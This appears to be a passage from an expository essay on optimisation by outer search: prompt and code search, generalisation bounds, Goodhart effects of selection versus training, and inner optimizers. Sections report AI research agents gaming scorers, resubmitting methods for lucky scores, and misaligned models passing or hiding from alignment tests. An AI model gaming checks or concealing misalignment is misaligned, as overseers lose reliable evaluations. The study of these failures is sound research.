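Code searches use a similar loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model alters some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the new versions. The top-ranked correct programs then go back into the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A survey, *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications.

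The evaluator in a code search often scores programs on the exact problem the developers want to solve. A faster way to multiply two matrices, for example, doesn't need to generalise to other problems. A prompt for the invoice pipeline does have to work on new questions, so only a held-out test can show what the search achieved. Success at code search is therefore weak evidence about how well prompt search generalises.

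Humans also contribute to these results outside the automated loop. Before AlphaEvolve starts, somebody has to write a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Each time they looked at a bad result and changed the evaluator, they took a step in a second, slower search, which the number of programs AlphaEvolve scores doesn't include.

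*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In a more controlled comparison, with the same budget and configuration, it beat two other open-source systems on six of nine problems. The details of the loop evidently make some difference when the budget is fixed, but nine problems are too few to say how much.

GEPA can also search for code. Agrawal and colleagues used it with GPT-4o to write programs for a specialised AMD chip, and measured how fully each program used the chip's ability to process many numbers at once. An agent that could revise each program up to ten times averaged 4.3%. Giving it access to technical manuals raised this to 16.3%, and adding MIPROv2 raised it to 19.0%. GEPA reached 30.5%. Reusing a single prompt from that search for every program gave 26.9%, so most of the gain came from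 general advice about the chip rather than instructions tailored to each program.

Some of that advice came from neither the model nor the scores. When a program failed to compile, the feedback function could use the error message to look up the relevant part of a manual and pass it to the proposer. A second experiment tested code for Nvidia chips on 35 tasks. The share of tasks where the generated program ran faster than the standard version rose from nearly zero to over 20%. Both results are preliminary, and in both experiments GEPA searched on the same tasks it was trying to solve.

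The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to coding agents (programs that use a language model to write software), which rewrite their own code. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, the system keeps an archive of agents and grows a branching tree from it, so it can pursue several lines of development at once. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on whole families of related agents. Both systems are designed to avoid getting stuck, as GEPA soon did when it always rewrote its top-scoring prompt.

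Self-modification also changes how to count the bits of selection. In most searches, the proposer stays the same, so the share of good proposals, q, falls as the easy improvements run out. If an agent edits its own code, some edits may make it better at finding the next one. Then q could rise during the search, and each improvement would need fewer bits than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much of the agent's skill comes from its code rather than from the underlying language model.

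### Why searched prompts overfit so little

An adaptive search can use thousands of bits from its scores, so Russo and Zou's bound allows it to overfit very badly. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to produce such overfitting in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They used a greedy search to write prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The search wrote these descriptions one token at a time. At each position it tried all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on the training images.

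For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with ten tokens each, the search takes 100 rounds, one per token. Each round tries all 49,408 possible tokens, for a total of 4.9 million variants. The search reached an error of 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on the test images, compared with a test error of 4.0% for descriptions written by people. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 14.2% in training and 18.0% in testing, compared with 22.1% for the human descriptions. On both datasets, the gap between training and test error was smaller than the improvement over the human descriptions, even after millions of evaluations.

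Akinwande and colleagues explain this with a bound that depends on how likely a language model considers the prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases is at most

r + √((−ln P + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

where r is the error on the n training cases and P is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt. An unlikely prompt has more room to encode accidents of the training images, so it gets a weaker guarantee.

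For the CIFAR-10 search, a bound that treats all token strings as equally likely guarantees an error below 12.8%. Using a language model for P lowers this to 6.3%. These two figures imply that 100 tokens count as 1,559 bits under the first bound and roughly 200 under the second. The search considered every token in the vocabulary, but the prompts it found can be specified in far fewer bits with a language model.

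They also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. An ordinary neural network can memorise random labels, but here training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels grew, because short descriptions couldn't separate the images in arbitrary ways.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't explain why CLIP can classify images well from a short description, and that it may not hold if CLIP was trained on those images. All the experiments also used image classifiers, which cannot produce a long chain of reasoning in response to a prompt.

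These results may not carry over to the invoice company, which has only 400 questions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When the search used only 20 images per class, or 200 in total, its training error was 2.0% but its test error was 13.8%. If the company's prompt took 100 bits to encode under a language model, the bound would allow a gap of about 32 points between accuracy on the 400 questions and accuracy on new ones. The real gap would probably be much smaller, but a bound that loose is not very useful as a guarantee.

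Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for arbitrary models and prompts, the number of training cases must grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt. Otherwise, there can be a model and a task for which some prompt succeeds on every training case and fails on almost everything else. Language models may be far from this worst case, but the theorem means that the good results with CLIP depend on the model as well as on the use of text.

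Such bounds do not apply when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. IFBench tests models on constraints that never appear in the training cases. With Qwen3 8B, a version of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches of the search scored 28.2% on IFBench, compared with 36.9% for the original prompt. The merging version did better than ordinary GEPA on HotpotQA, where the training and test questions came from the same source.

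### What a prompt can make a model do

Some theorists have proved that prompts can't teach a model certain things, which seems to conflict with other proofs that the right prompt can make a model compute anything.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that there is a limit to what text prompts and prefixes can do. Prefixes are lists of freely adjustable numbers that developers place in front of the input. The argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each attention layer gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A prefix takes a share λ of the total, so the weight of each token in the rest of the input is multiplied by 1 − λ.

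Suppose one layer of the invoice model gives 0.6 of its attention to the total on a bill, 0.3 to the tax and 0.1 to the date. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The total still gets twice as much attention as the tax, and no prefix in that layer can reverse their order. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* concludes that prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than training all the weights. They can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but they can't teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

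This limit is weaker in a language model with many layers, because the attention weights keep their ratios only within one layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. A prefix in a lower layer changes the information that reaches the layers above, which may then attend to quite different tokens. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found in experiments that prefixes can change attention patterns substantially, and that longer prefixes change them more. Its prefixes still performed badly, so fixed attention can't be the only reason prefixes fall short of full training.

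*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives what may be a better example of what prompts can't do. Suppose a model was trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally likely, and developers now want it to predict coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. They could put a sequence of flips in the prompt, but any sequence would either make the model predict a bias near a single value or leave it unsure, and none would restrict it to those two possibilities. In the experiments, adjustable prefixes improved the predictions but never made them optimal, while training the weights was more flexible.

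By contrast, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that with a suitable model, a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. They also give bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for text. They designed one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions such as moving left on a tape or writing a 1. The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step, so that it can keep track of where it is. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are infinitely many computable functions and the transformer has a finite size.

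| Work | Which model | What goes before the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Any given model, one layer at a time | Text or adjustable numbers | Attention within the input keeps its ratios |
| Yu and colleagues | Any given model | Text | For some sets of questions, no model can produce every possible set of answers |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | One that suits the proof | Adjustable numbers | The model can approximate any continuous function |
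| Qiu, Xu and colleagues | One built by hand to run programs | Text that contains a program | The model can compute any computable function |

The results are compatible because they concern different models. The two positive results show that there exists a model that the right prompt can make do almost anything, but that model can be chosen to suit the proof. Developers searching for a prompt already have a model trained on text, and nothing guarantees that its weights include a procedure for running arbitrary programs reliably. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends universal approximation to transformers with random weights, so a specially designed model may not always be necessary, but developers would still have to find the prompt.

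The theorems also make different assumptions about attention. The transformer designed by Qiu, Xu and colleagues uses exact arithmetic and puts all its attention on the best-matching tokens, however long the prompt is. In the transformers studied by Yu and colleagues, attention spreads over the whole text, so the question has less influence as the prompt gets longer. With a long enough prompt, the model gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and final token. Yu and colleagues also prove that if a model is designed in advance for a known set of questions, prompts can make it give any answers up to a fixed length.

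Short prompts, by contrast, cannot produce most long answers. Specifying a 1,000-token answer takes ten times as many bits as specifying a 100-token prompt, so there are far too few 100-token prompts to produce every 1,000-token answer. A short prompt can still produce a long, useful answer, but only if the model already makes that answer much more likely than a random string.

Finding the best prompt can also be extremely hard. Yu and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses transformers constructed so that finding the prompt amounts to solving a difficult logic puzzle. Ordinary language models are much easier to search, because a clear description of the job is often close to a good prompt. If they were not, GEPA could hardly have improved its pipelines with a few dozen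 proposals.

The hand-built transformer is still a useful picture of a pipeline, with the prompt as the program and the weights as the machine that runs it. Gradient training has to build the machine first, and prompt search can then choose only among programs that machine can run.

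## Does selecting on a metric distort it as much as training on it?

Suppose a prompt search and a reinforcement-learning run raise the invoice pipeline's score by the same amount. The developers would still want to know whether a high score remains good evidence of correct answers. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If every kind of optimisation had this effect equally, a few bits of outer search would distort the score as much as the same number of bits of gradient training.

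### Resampling until a model passes

In March 2025, an AI safety researcher argued that selecting on a metric distorts it less than training on it does. In the researcher's example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals they intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

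One strategy is to train a model using a random idea, run the test only at the end, and start again with another idea if the model fails. Out of 100 such runs, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The other strategy is to penalise failing the test during training. Suppose a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model would let it pass the test while staying misaligned. Gradient training will probably find that change. All 90 misaligned models then pass along with the 10 aligned ones, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. The researcher considers this outcome likely but not certain, because it depends on the path training takes through the space of weights.

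The researcher also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

Since 18% of runs pass, developers who resample need only about 5.6 runs on average to get a pass, which is 2.5 bits of selection. Training a model to pass also counts as 2.5 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. KL divergence differs little between the two strategies too. Calculated from the same figures, it is 2.5 bits for resampling and at least 3.0 for training on the test. Two processes with the same number of bits can therefore have very different effects, because the number doesn't show which of the passing models each process favours.

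The result depends heavily on the starting figures. The researcher concedes that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, resampling raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Seven such tests would raise it to 56% if their errors were unrelated, but if aligned models passed each test 90% of the time, the developers would need about 118 training runs.

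The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Critics objected that ideas from one research community probably succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. Resampling then gives no benefit on average, because it continues until a model passes, even if every idea produces misaligned models. The number of failures would still be evidence of whether the passing model is aligned. The chance that it is aligned would be 50% if it passed at the first attempt, 10% after one failure and about 1% after two. The researcher agreed that resampling helps only when some ideas work and others don't.

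### When training on the test could be better

Another researcher replied that there is no sharp line between metrics for training and metrics for selection. An ordinary training loss already contains many rough proxies for good behaviour, and developers choose which others to add. The reply compares the options with Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

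Training can change both factors on the right. In the original example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Suppose that training on the test makes it useless, so the ratio falls to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developers would then have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from resampling, and would need only one run.

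Rewarding a weak model for honest behaviour might make it honest if its values settle early, before it is capable of fooling the test. The same reward might only make a much more capable model better at hiding dishonesty. Training on a bad test can also do harm. For example, if a test counts the mistakes a model admits, an honest model with small faults may fail while a dishonest one passes.

The reply also questions how much it matters that a small change in the weights can turn a failing model into a passing one. If the rest of the loss already favours the failing version by ten units, adding a one-unit penalty for failure will change little. A company may also be unwilling to discard several training runs that cost billions of dollars each. The reply recommends using a good test on cheaper trial runs to find and drop bad training ideas.

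As the reply argues, resampling isn't always better. But developers who train on their only test can no longer use it to check whether the share of aligned models rose, so they would need another test with different weaknesses. One proposed experiment would train a model against one misalignment detector and measure how well other detectors still catch the behaviour.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same proxy

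In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared selection with training, using proxies whose errors they could measure. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling (selection) or reinforcement learning (training), and tracked the gold score.

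The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

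The formulas imply that best-of-n loses its whole gain in gold score at four times the divergence where the score peaks, and reinforcement learning at 7.4 times. But the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at n = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples, assuming the formula held that far.

Selection can still pick bad answers long before that. The table shows what best-of-n chose, using a proxy with 12 million weights, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

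| Answers sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The first ten samples already included the correct answer, but the proxy scored the tornado answer higher. Results on single questions are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

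At equal KL divergence, best-of-n improved and distorted the answers more than reinforcement learning did. The two methods use divergence differently, so this doesn't make selection the more dangerous one. Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers only by favouring high scores. Reinforcement learning changes the model repeatedly, and many of those changes move it away from the original without affecting the reward. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot with little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise.

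At equal proxy scores, the methods' results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. So selection didn't clearly distort this kind of metric less than training did for the same improvement in score. One reason for the difference from the alignment example may be that the models in these experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

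Random noise in the proxy, like that in the invoice sweep, can't explain why the gold score fell, because it slows the true gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### How much selection a metric can support

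More data makes a proxy more reliable, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from normally distributed qualities using only comparisons between pairs. They prove that the average true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

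The K term gives the same limit as Mroueh's bound. The M term follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can be expected to beat the best relevant answer among those 2M. With 10,000 comparisons, all relevant, the limit on useful divergence is 9.9 nats, or 14.3 bits. Doubling the data adds about one bit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it held both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. On this evidence, a metric built from little data runs out of useful information after a few bits, whichever method uses it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that best-of-n often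 achieves a better trade-off between quality and divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so best-of-n may also exhaust the metric's useful information at a lower divergence.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat selection

Selection can fail completely if a metric's errors are occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and study a process that accepts only outcomes above a threshold. This is the same resampling as in the alignment example, except that the threshold can keep rising.

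If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough that extreme errors are very rare, raising the threshold increases the true quality of what is selected without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the gains eventually disappear. Almost everything above a very high threshold then got there through an extreme error, so its true quality is only average.

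Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of the metric having an error larger than x is 0.01/x. Among ten variants, an error above 1 is unlikely, and the winner is about 1.4 standard deviations better than average. Among 10,000 variants, the largest error is typically around 100, which decides the winner, so the winner's true quality is barely above average. The larger search applies ten more bits of selection and loses nearly all of the benefit, though it uses no gradients.

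Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Mixing the highest-scoring one into 1% of a model's outputs would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it, and real errors are probably not independent of quality.

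The size of the error in the invoice company's accuracy metric is limited, because no pipeline can score above 100%. If the company selected on money saved each quarter instead, a single accounting error could outweigh every real saving. Even with the cap on accuracy, a variant that got 100% by exploiting a flaw in the scorer would beat one that legitimately scored 85%, and a longer search would be more likely to find such an exploit.

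### When the search learns from the metric

The 50% figure in the alignment example holds only if the developers ignore earlier models' test results when they choose each new idea. In an adaptive search, later variants can refine any trick that raised an earlier score, which makes the search more like Bob's poster than Alice's survey.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly supervised strong model it recovered. The agents recovered 97% of the gap on one dataset, compared with 23% for methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week.

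The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the highest score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also exploited scoring weaknesses the researchers hadn't predicted. The best method still worked on two new kinds of task, but another worked on only one of them. A third method brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model.

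Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built stronger safeguards into a similar search. For each of ten problems, such as deception and obeying instructions hidden in documents, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the results to design their next methods. The small model was trained with gradients, but the benchmark scores influenced that training only through the agents' choices.

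The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also held out another benchmark for each problem and tested with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios over several turns of conversation.

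The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems, and the methods chosen for the Petri audits did better under Petri in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues chose those methods partly by their held-out scores, so Petri was the only test they had not used for selection. Each winner came from roughly 150 scored methods. Choosing one from a fixed list of that size would be 7.2 bits of selection, but these agents could build on earlier results.

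The improvement depended on using several benchmarks at once. When agents optimised a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three further teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark (a test of whether a model resists tricks to make it help with harmful requests), and their winners showed almost no average improvement on the others. A few bits of adaptive selection were therefore enough to raise a score without a matching improvement in the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

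The researchers also audited methods from different positions in two of the rankings. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the corresponding scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The top 1% of a ranking represents 6.6 bits of selection, but the winners were only about as safe as the middle methods. The middle methods may already have benefited from selection, since agents built on earlier successes. With only four methods audited per problem, it is also unclear whether the gains had stopped or just become small.

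The search also put pressure on its safeguards. In a larger experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring submission more than doubled the score of the best acceptable one, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check, and the accepted winner barely passed. In the main experiments, all ten reported methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check allowed this because it could reliably detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. Some of the loss may be a normal side effect of safety training, but the check gave the agents no reason to avoid it.

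The researchers found outright cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Petri was the metric the agent optimised, so the result can't show how well the improvement carries over to an independent test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are hard to check, and that automated research on them could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. For those tasks, developers may have no held-out benchmark to reveal the distortion.

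## Can outer search build goal-directed structure from scratch?

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments could raise benchmark scores in about 150 attempts partly because a capable language model wrote every method they tried. Outer search is much harder when it starts from parts that can't plan, because it would have to find a planning mechanism using only scores.

### Byrnes's argument from slow runs

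In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that outer search is too slow to build goal-directed structure from scratch. He imagines a search over learning algorithms that must each build a general understanding of the world on their own. To score an algorithm, developers must run it long enough to see how well it learns. A human brain takes many years to build such an understanding, so Byrnes expects early versions of such an algorithm to need at least weeks or months per run.

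At that speed, a company testing ten algorithms at a time for a month each would collect only 120 scores a year. Picking the best from a fixed list of 120 is 6.9 bits of selection. If the search adapts and each score can take 401 values, as in the invoice example, the ceiling is about 1,040 bits, but practical searches fall far short. Byrnes expects "dozens of bits", whereas he says many gigabytes of information went into training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

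Byrnes concludes that an outer search can tune an algorithm that humans designed but can't do most of the design work. He also doubts that developers would leave such a slow search to run by itself. They would look at each result, work out what went wrong and rewrite the code.

Byrnes judges who did the design work by whether humans can understand the result. If a trained system contained a tree search (a procedure that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves) that its developers didn't know about, he would attribute most of the design to the outer algorithm. He thinks building a black box like that takes a great many bits.

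A commenter offered a counterexample from 2021, in which Co-Reyes and colleagues used evolutionary search to find loss functions for reinforcement learning. One of their searches arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Byrnes replied that the loss function contained at most 104 bits by his calculation, while the rest of the agent would probably take thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express existing algorithms. Their search space was enormous, with up to 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, but it was a tiny part of the space of all algorithms, and humans had chosen a part that contained good ones.

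Other commenters pointed to GPT-3, which can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that no human designed. This shows that automated search can produce a learning algorithm, but the search was gradient training. One commenter thought weak progress in searching for learning algorithms justified raising the estimated compute for the approach from 10²⁸ to 10³³ operations, but not ruling it out.

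I think the argument depends more on how slow each run is than on how many bits a design requires. Byrnes says learning algorithms work by simple, general principles, which is one reason he expects humans to invent them. A simple algorithm has a short description, so a search needs fewer bits to find it. He guesses that specifying how the regions of the neocortex connect would take hundreds or low thousands of bits. A search that took only a millisecond to score each candidate could collect that much information very quickly.

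### When it pays to build an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when a selection process does better by building an optimizer than by tuning behaviour directly. The process can apply P bits of optimization in total. Its task comes in M varieties, each of which needs completely different behaviour. An inner optimizer adds x bits of optimization to whichever variety it meets, but costs f(x) bits to build. The process spreads its remaining bits evenly over the varieties, so each variety receives

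(P − f(x))/M + x bits

where f(x) can't be more than P. The process does best by choosing the x that makes this total as large as possible.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000,000 and M is 10,000. Tuning alone gives each variety 100 bits. Suppose also that each bit of inner optimization takes 5,000 bits to build, and that the available computing power limits x to 50. The strongest possible optimizer then takes 250,000 bits to build. This leaves 75 bits of tuning for each variety, and the optimizer adds 50, for a total of 125.

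With only 1,000 varieties, tuning alone would give each one 1,000 bits, and building the same optimizer would reduce each variety's total to 800. The two options give equal totals at 5,000 varieties, where each bit of inner optimization takes away one bit of tuning from every variety. Under this model, optimizers are therefore more likely to appear when tasks are diverse.

If P is only 300, the process can't produce even a one-bit optimizer. The formula does allow 0.06 bits of inner optimization, which is more than the 0.03 bits per variety that tuning would provide. But a planning procedure presumably needs some minimum machinery to work at all, so the realistic requirement for even a very weak optimizer would start well above zero.

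Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that nothing learned on one variety helps with another, which is false for most real tasks. In the invoice pipeline, one rule for reading foreign currencies helps with many questions, so the effective number of varieties is much smaller than the number of questions. The model also assumes that the process will find the best x. But a search that improves a system in small steps needs a path on which nearly every step helps, and an optimizer may bring no benefit until much of it is built.

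The most important unknown is f(x), which depends on what humans have already built. If each bit of inner optimization takes 5,000 bits of outer search, the invoice company's searches could not build any, because their degrees of freedom allow at most 1,689 bits. But a search needs only one bit to turn on a ready-made option that picks the best of five drafts, which adds about 2.3 bits of selection to every answer. So the model supports Byrnes only when the search has to build the optimizer itself.

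### Why a narrow search might favour compact planners

In the same work, Hubinger and colleagues describe an opposing effect, which they call an information funnel. Gradient training sets every weight of a network directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which determines a brain's detailed structure only indirectly. The genome is far too small to list every connection, so evolution favours brains with a compact description. They suggest that this may favour optimizers, because a procedure for finding good behaviour can be much shorter than a list of the behaviour itself. They add that a search over network architectures might have a similar funnel if it had to find one rule for creating networks that solve many different problems.

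In the numerical example, storing 100 bits of tuned behaviour for each of 10,000 varieties takes a million bits, so a search that can write only 2,000 bits can't do it. If a general planning procedure fits into 2,000 bits, it may be the only way for the search to do well on most varieties.

A funnel limits how long a search's descriptions can be, and the evaluation budget limits how many the search can try. A search favours compact planners only if its descriptions are long enough to specify one and it can try enough of them to find it. The invoice company's hyperparameter sweep fails the first condition because its 24 bits are enough to choose among mechanisms that developers have written, but not to describe a new one.

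*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that compactness is not enough for gradient descent to favor search. The shortest program for a task is often an explicit search with a simple objective, but such a program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than computer time. Gradient training, however, adjusts a network with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and whatever the network uses to compare candidates can't be used to produce a better direct response. The essay therefore predicts that gradient training will produce large collections of heuristics more often than searches.

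Byrnes's essay gives AlphaStar as an example of strong performance that probably doesn't involve comparing many candidate actions. He also expects a network built mainly from matrix multiplications to run a tree search much more slowly than ordinary code, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because it would have to imitate the search very awkwardly. A commenter on the essay expected the slowdown to be much less than a factor of ten for almost any algorithm people care about.

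In reply to the objection, John Wentworth argued that some heuristics speed up search on a wide range of problems, and that search is recursive, so the same machinery can also solve the smaller problems that make up a large one. On that view, an efficient inner search would examine few complete candidates and might need only modest computation. Even according to the essay that raised the objection, gradient training might still favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. The essay also exempts evolution from the objection, because the genome is a bottleneck that favours short descriptions.

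The objection seems weaker for outer search over code than for gradient training. A program can loop for as long as its time limit allows, and if the search could write a planning procedure, a metric that measures only accuracy would not select against a slow one. If the invoice company added response time to its metric, programs would be penalised for the time they spend comparing drafts.

### Searches that started from simple parts

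Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of whether score-only search can build an optimizer. In *AutoML-Zero*, they searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, written as short programs using a set of 65 mathematical operations. The operations went no further than high-school mathematics and included no derivatives, so any use of gradients had to come from the search.

Each program has three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" produces an answer to an example, and "Learn" runs once the correct answer is available. The search keeps a population of programs. In each round it picks a few at random, copies the best one with a random change, and deletes the oldest program in the population. The change might add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's arguments, or rewrite a whole part.

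Good programs are very rare in this space. Even after the researchers removed unnecessary operations and fixed the length of each part of the program, only one random program in 10 million beat the human-designed reference at fitting a linear relationship. Finding one takes 23 bits of selection. For some other simple tasks, as few as one in 10¹² did, which corresponds to 40 bits. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. On nonlinear data, random search found no good programs.

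Real and colleagues then generated data from small neural networks and ran the evolutionary search again. When they scored programs on a single task, the winning program contained the weights of the network that had generated the data, written in as constants. With as many as 100 tasks, each with different weights, the search instead produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent with backpropagation. It calculated the error, worked backwards through the two layers and adjusted both.

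This matches the prediction of Hubinger and colleagues' model. Storing the answer is more efficient when there is one variety of task, but building a general procedure is more efficient when there are 100. The procedure is also compact, with only 14 instructions in the published program. If each instruction takes about 15 bits to specify (six for the operation and nine for memory addresses), the whole program takes about 210 bits. Finding an equally good program would take fewer bits of selection, because many other programs do the same thing.

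The result counts against a strong version of Byrnes's claim, since a search that received only scores built an optimizer from parts that were not optimizers. But humans wrote the loop that runs "Learn" after every example, gave it the correct answer, and chose tasks that a small neural network could solve. In this experiment they also limited the search to operations such a network uses. The program the search found changes weights to reduce its prediction error, but it doesn't choose actions in an environment or look ahead.

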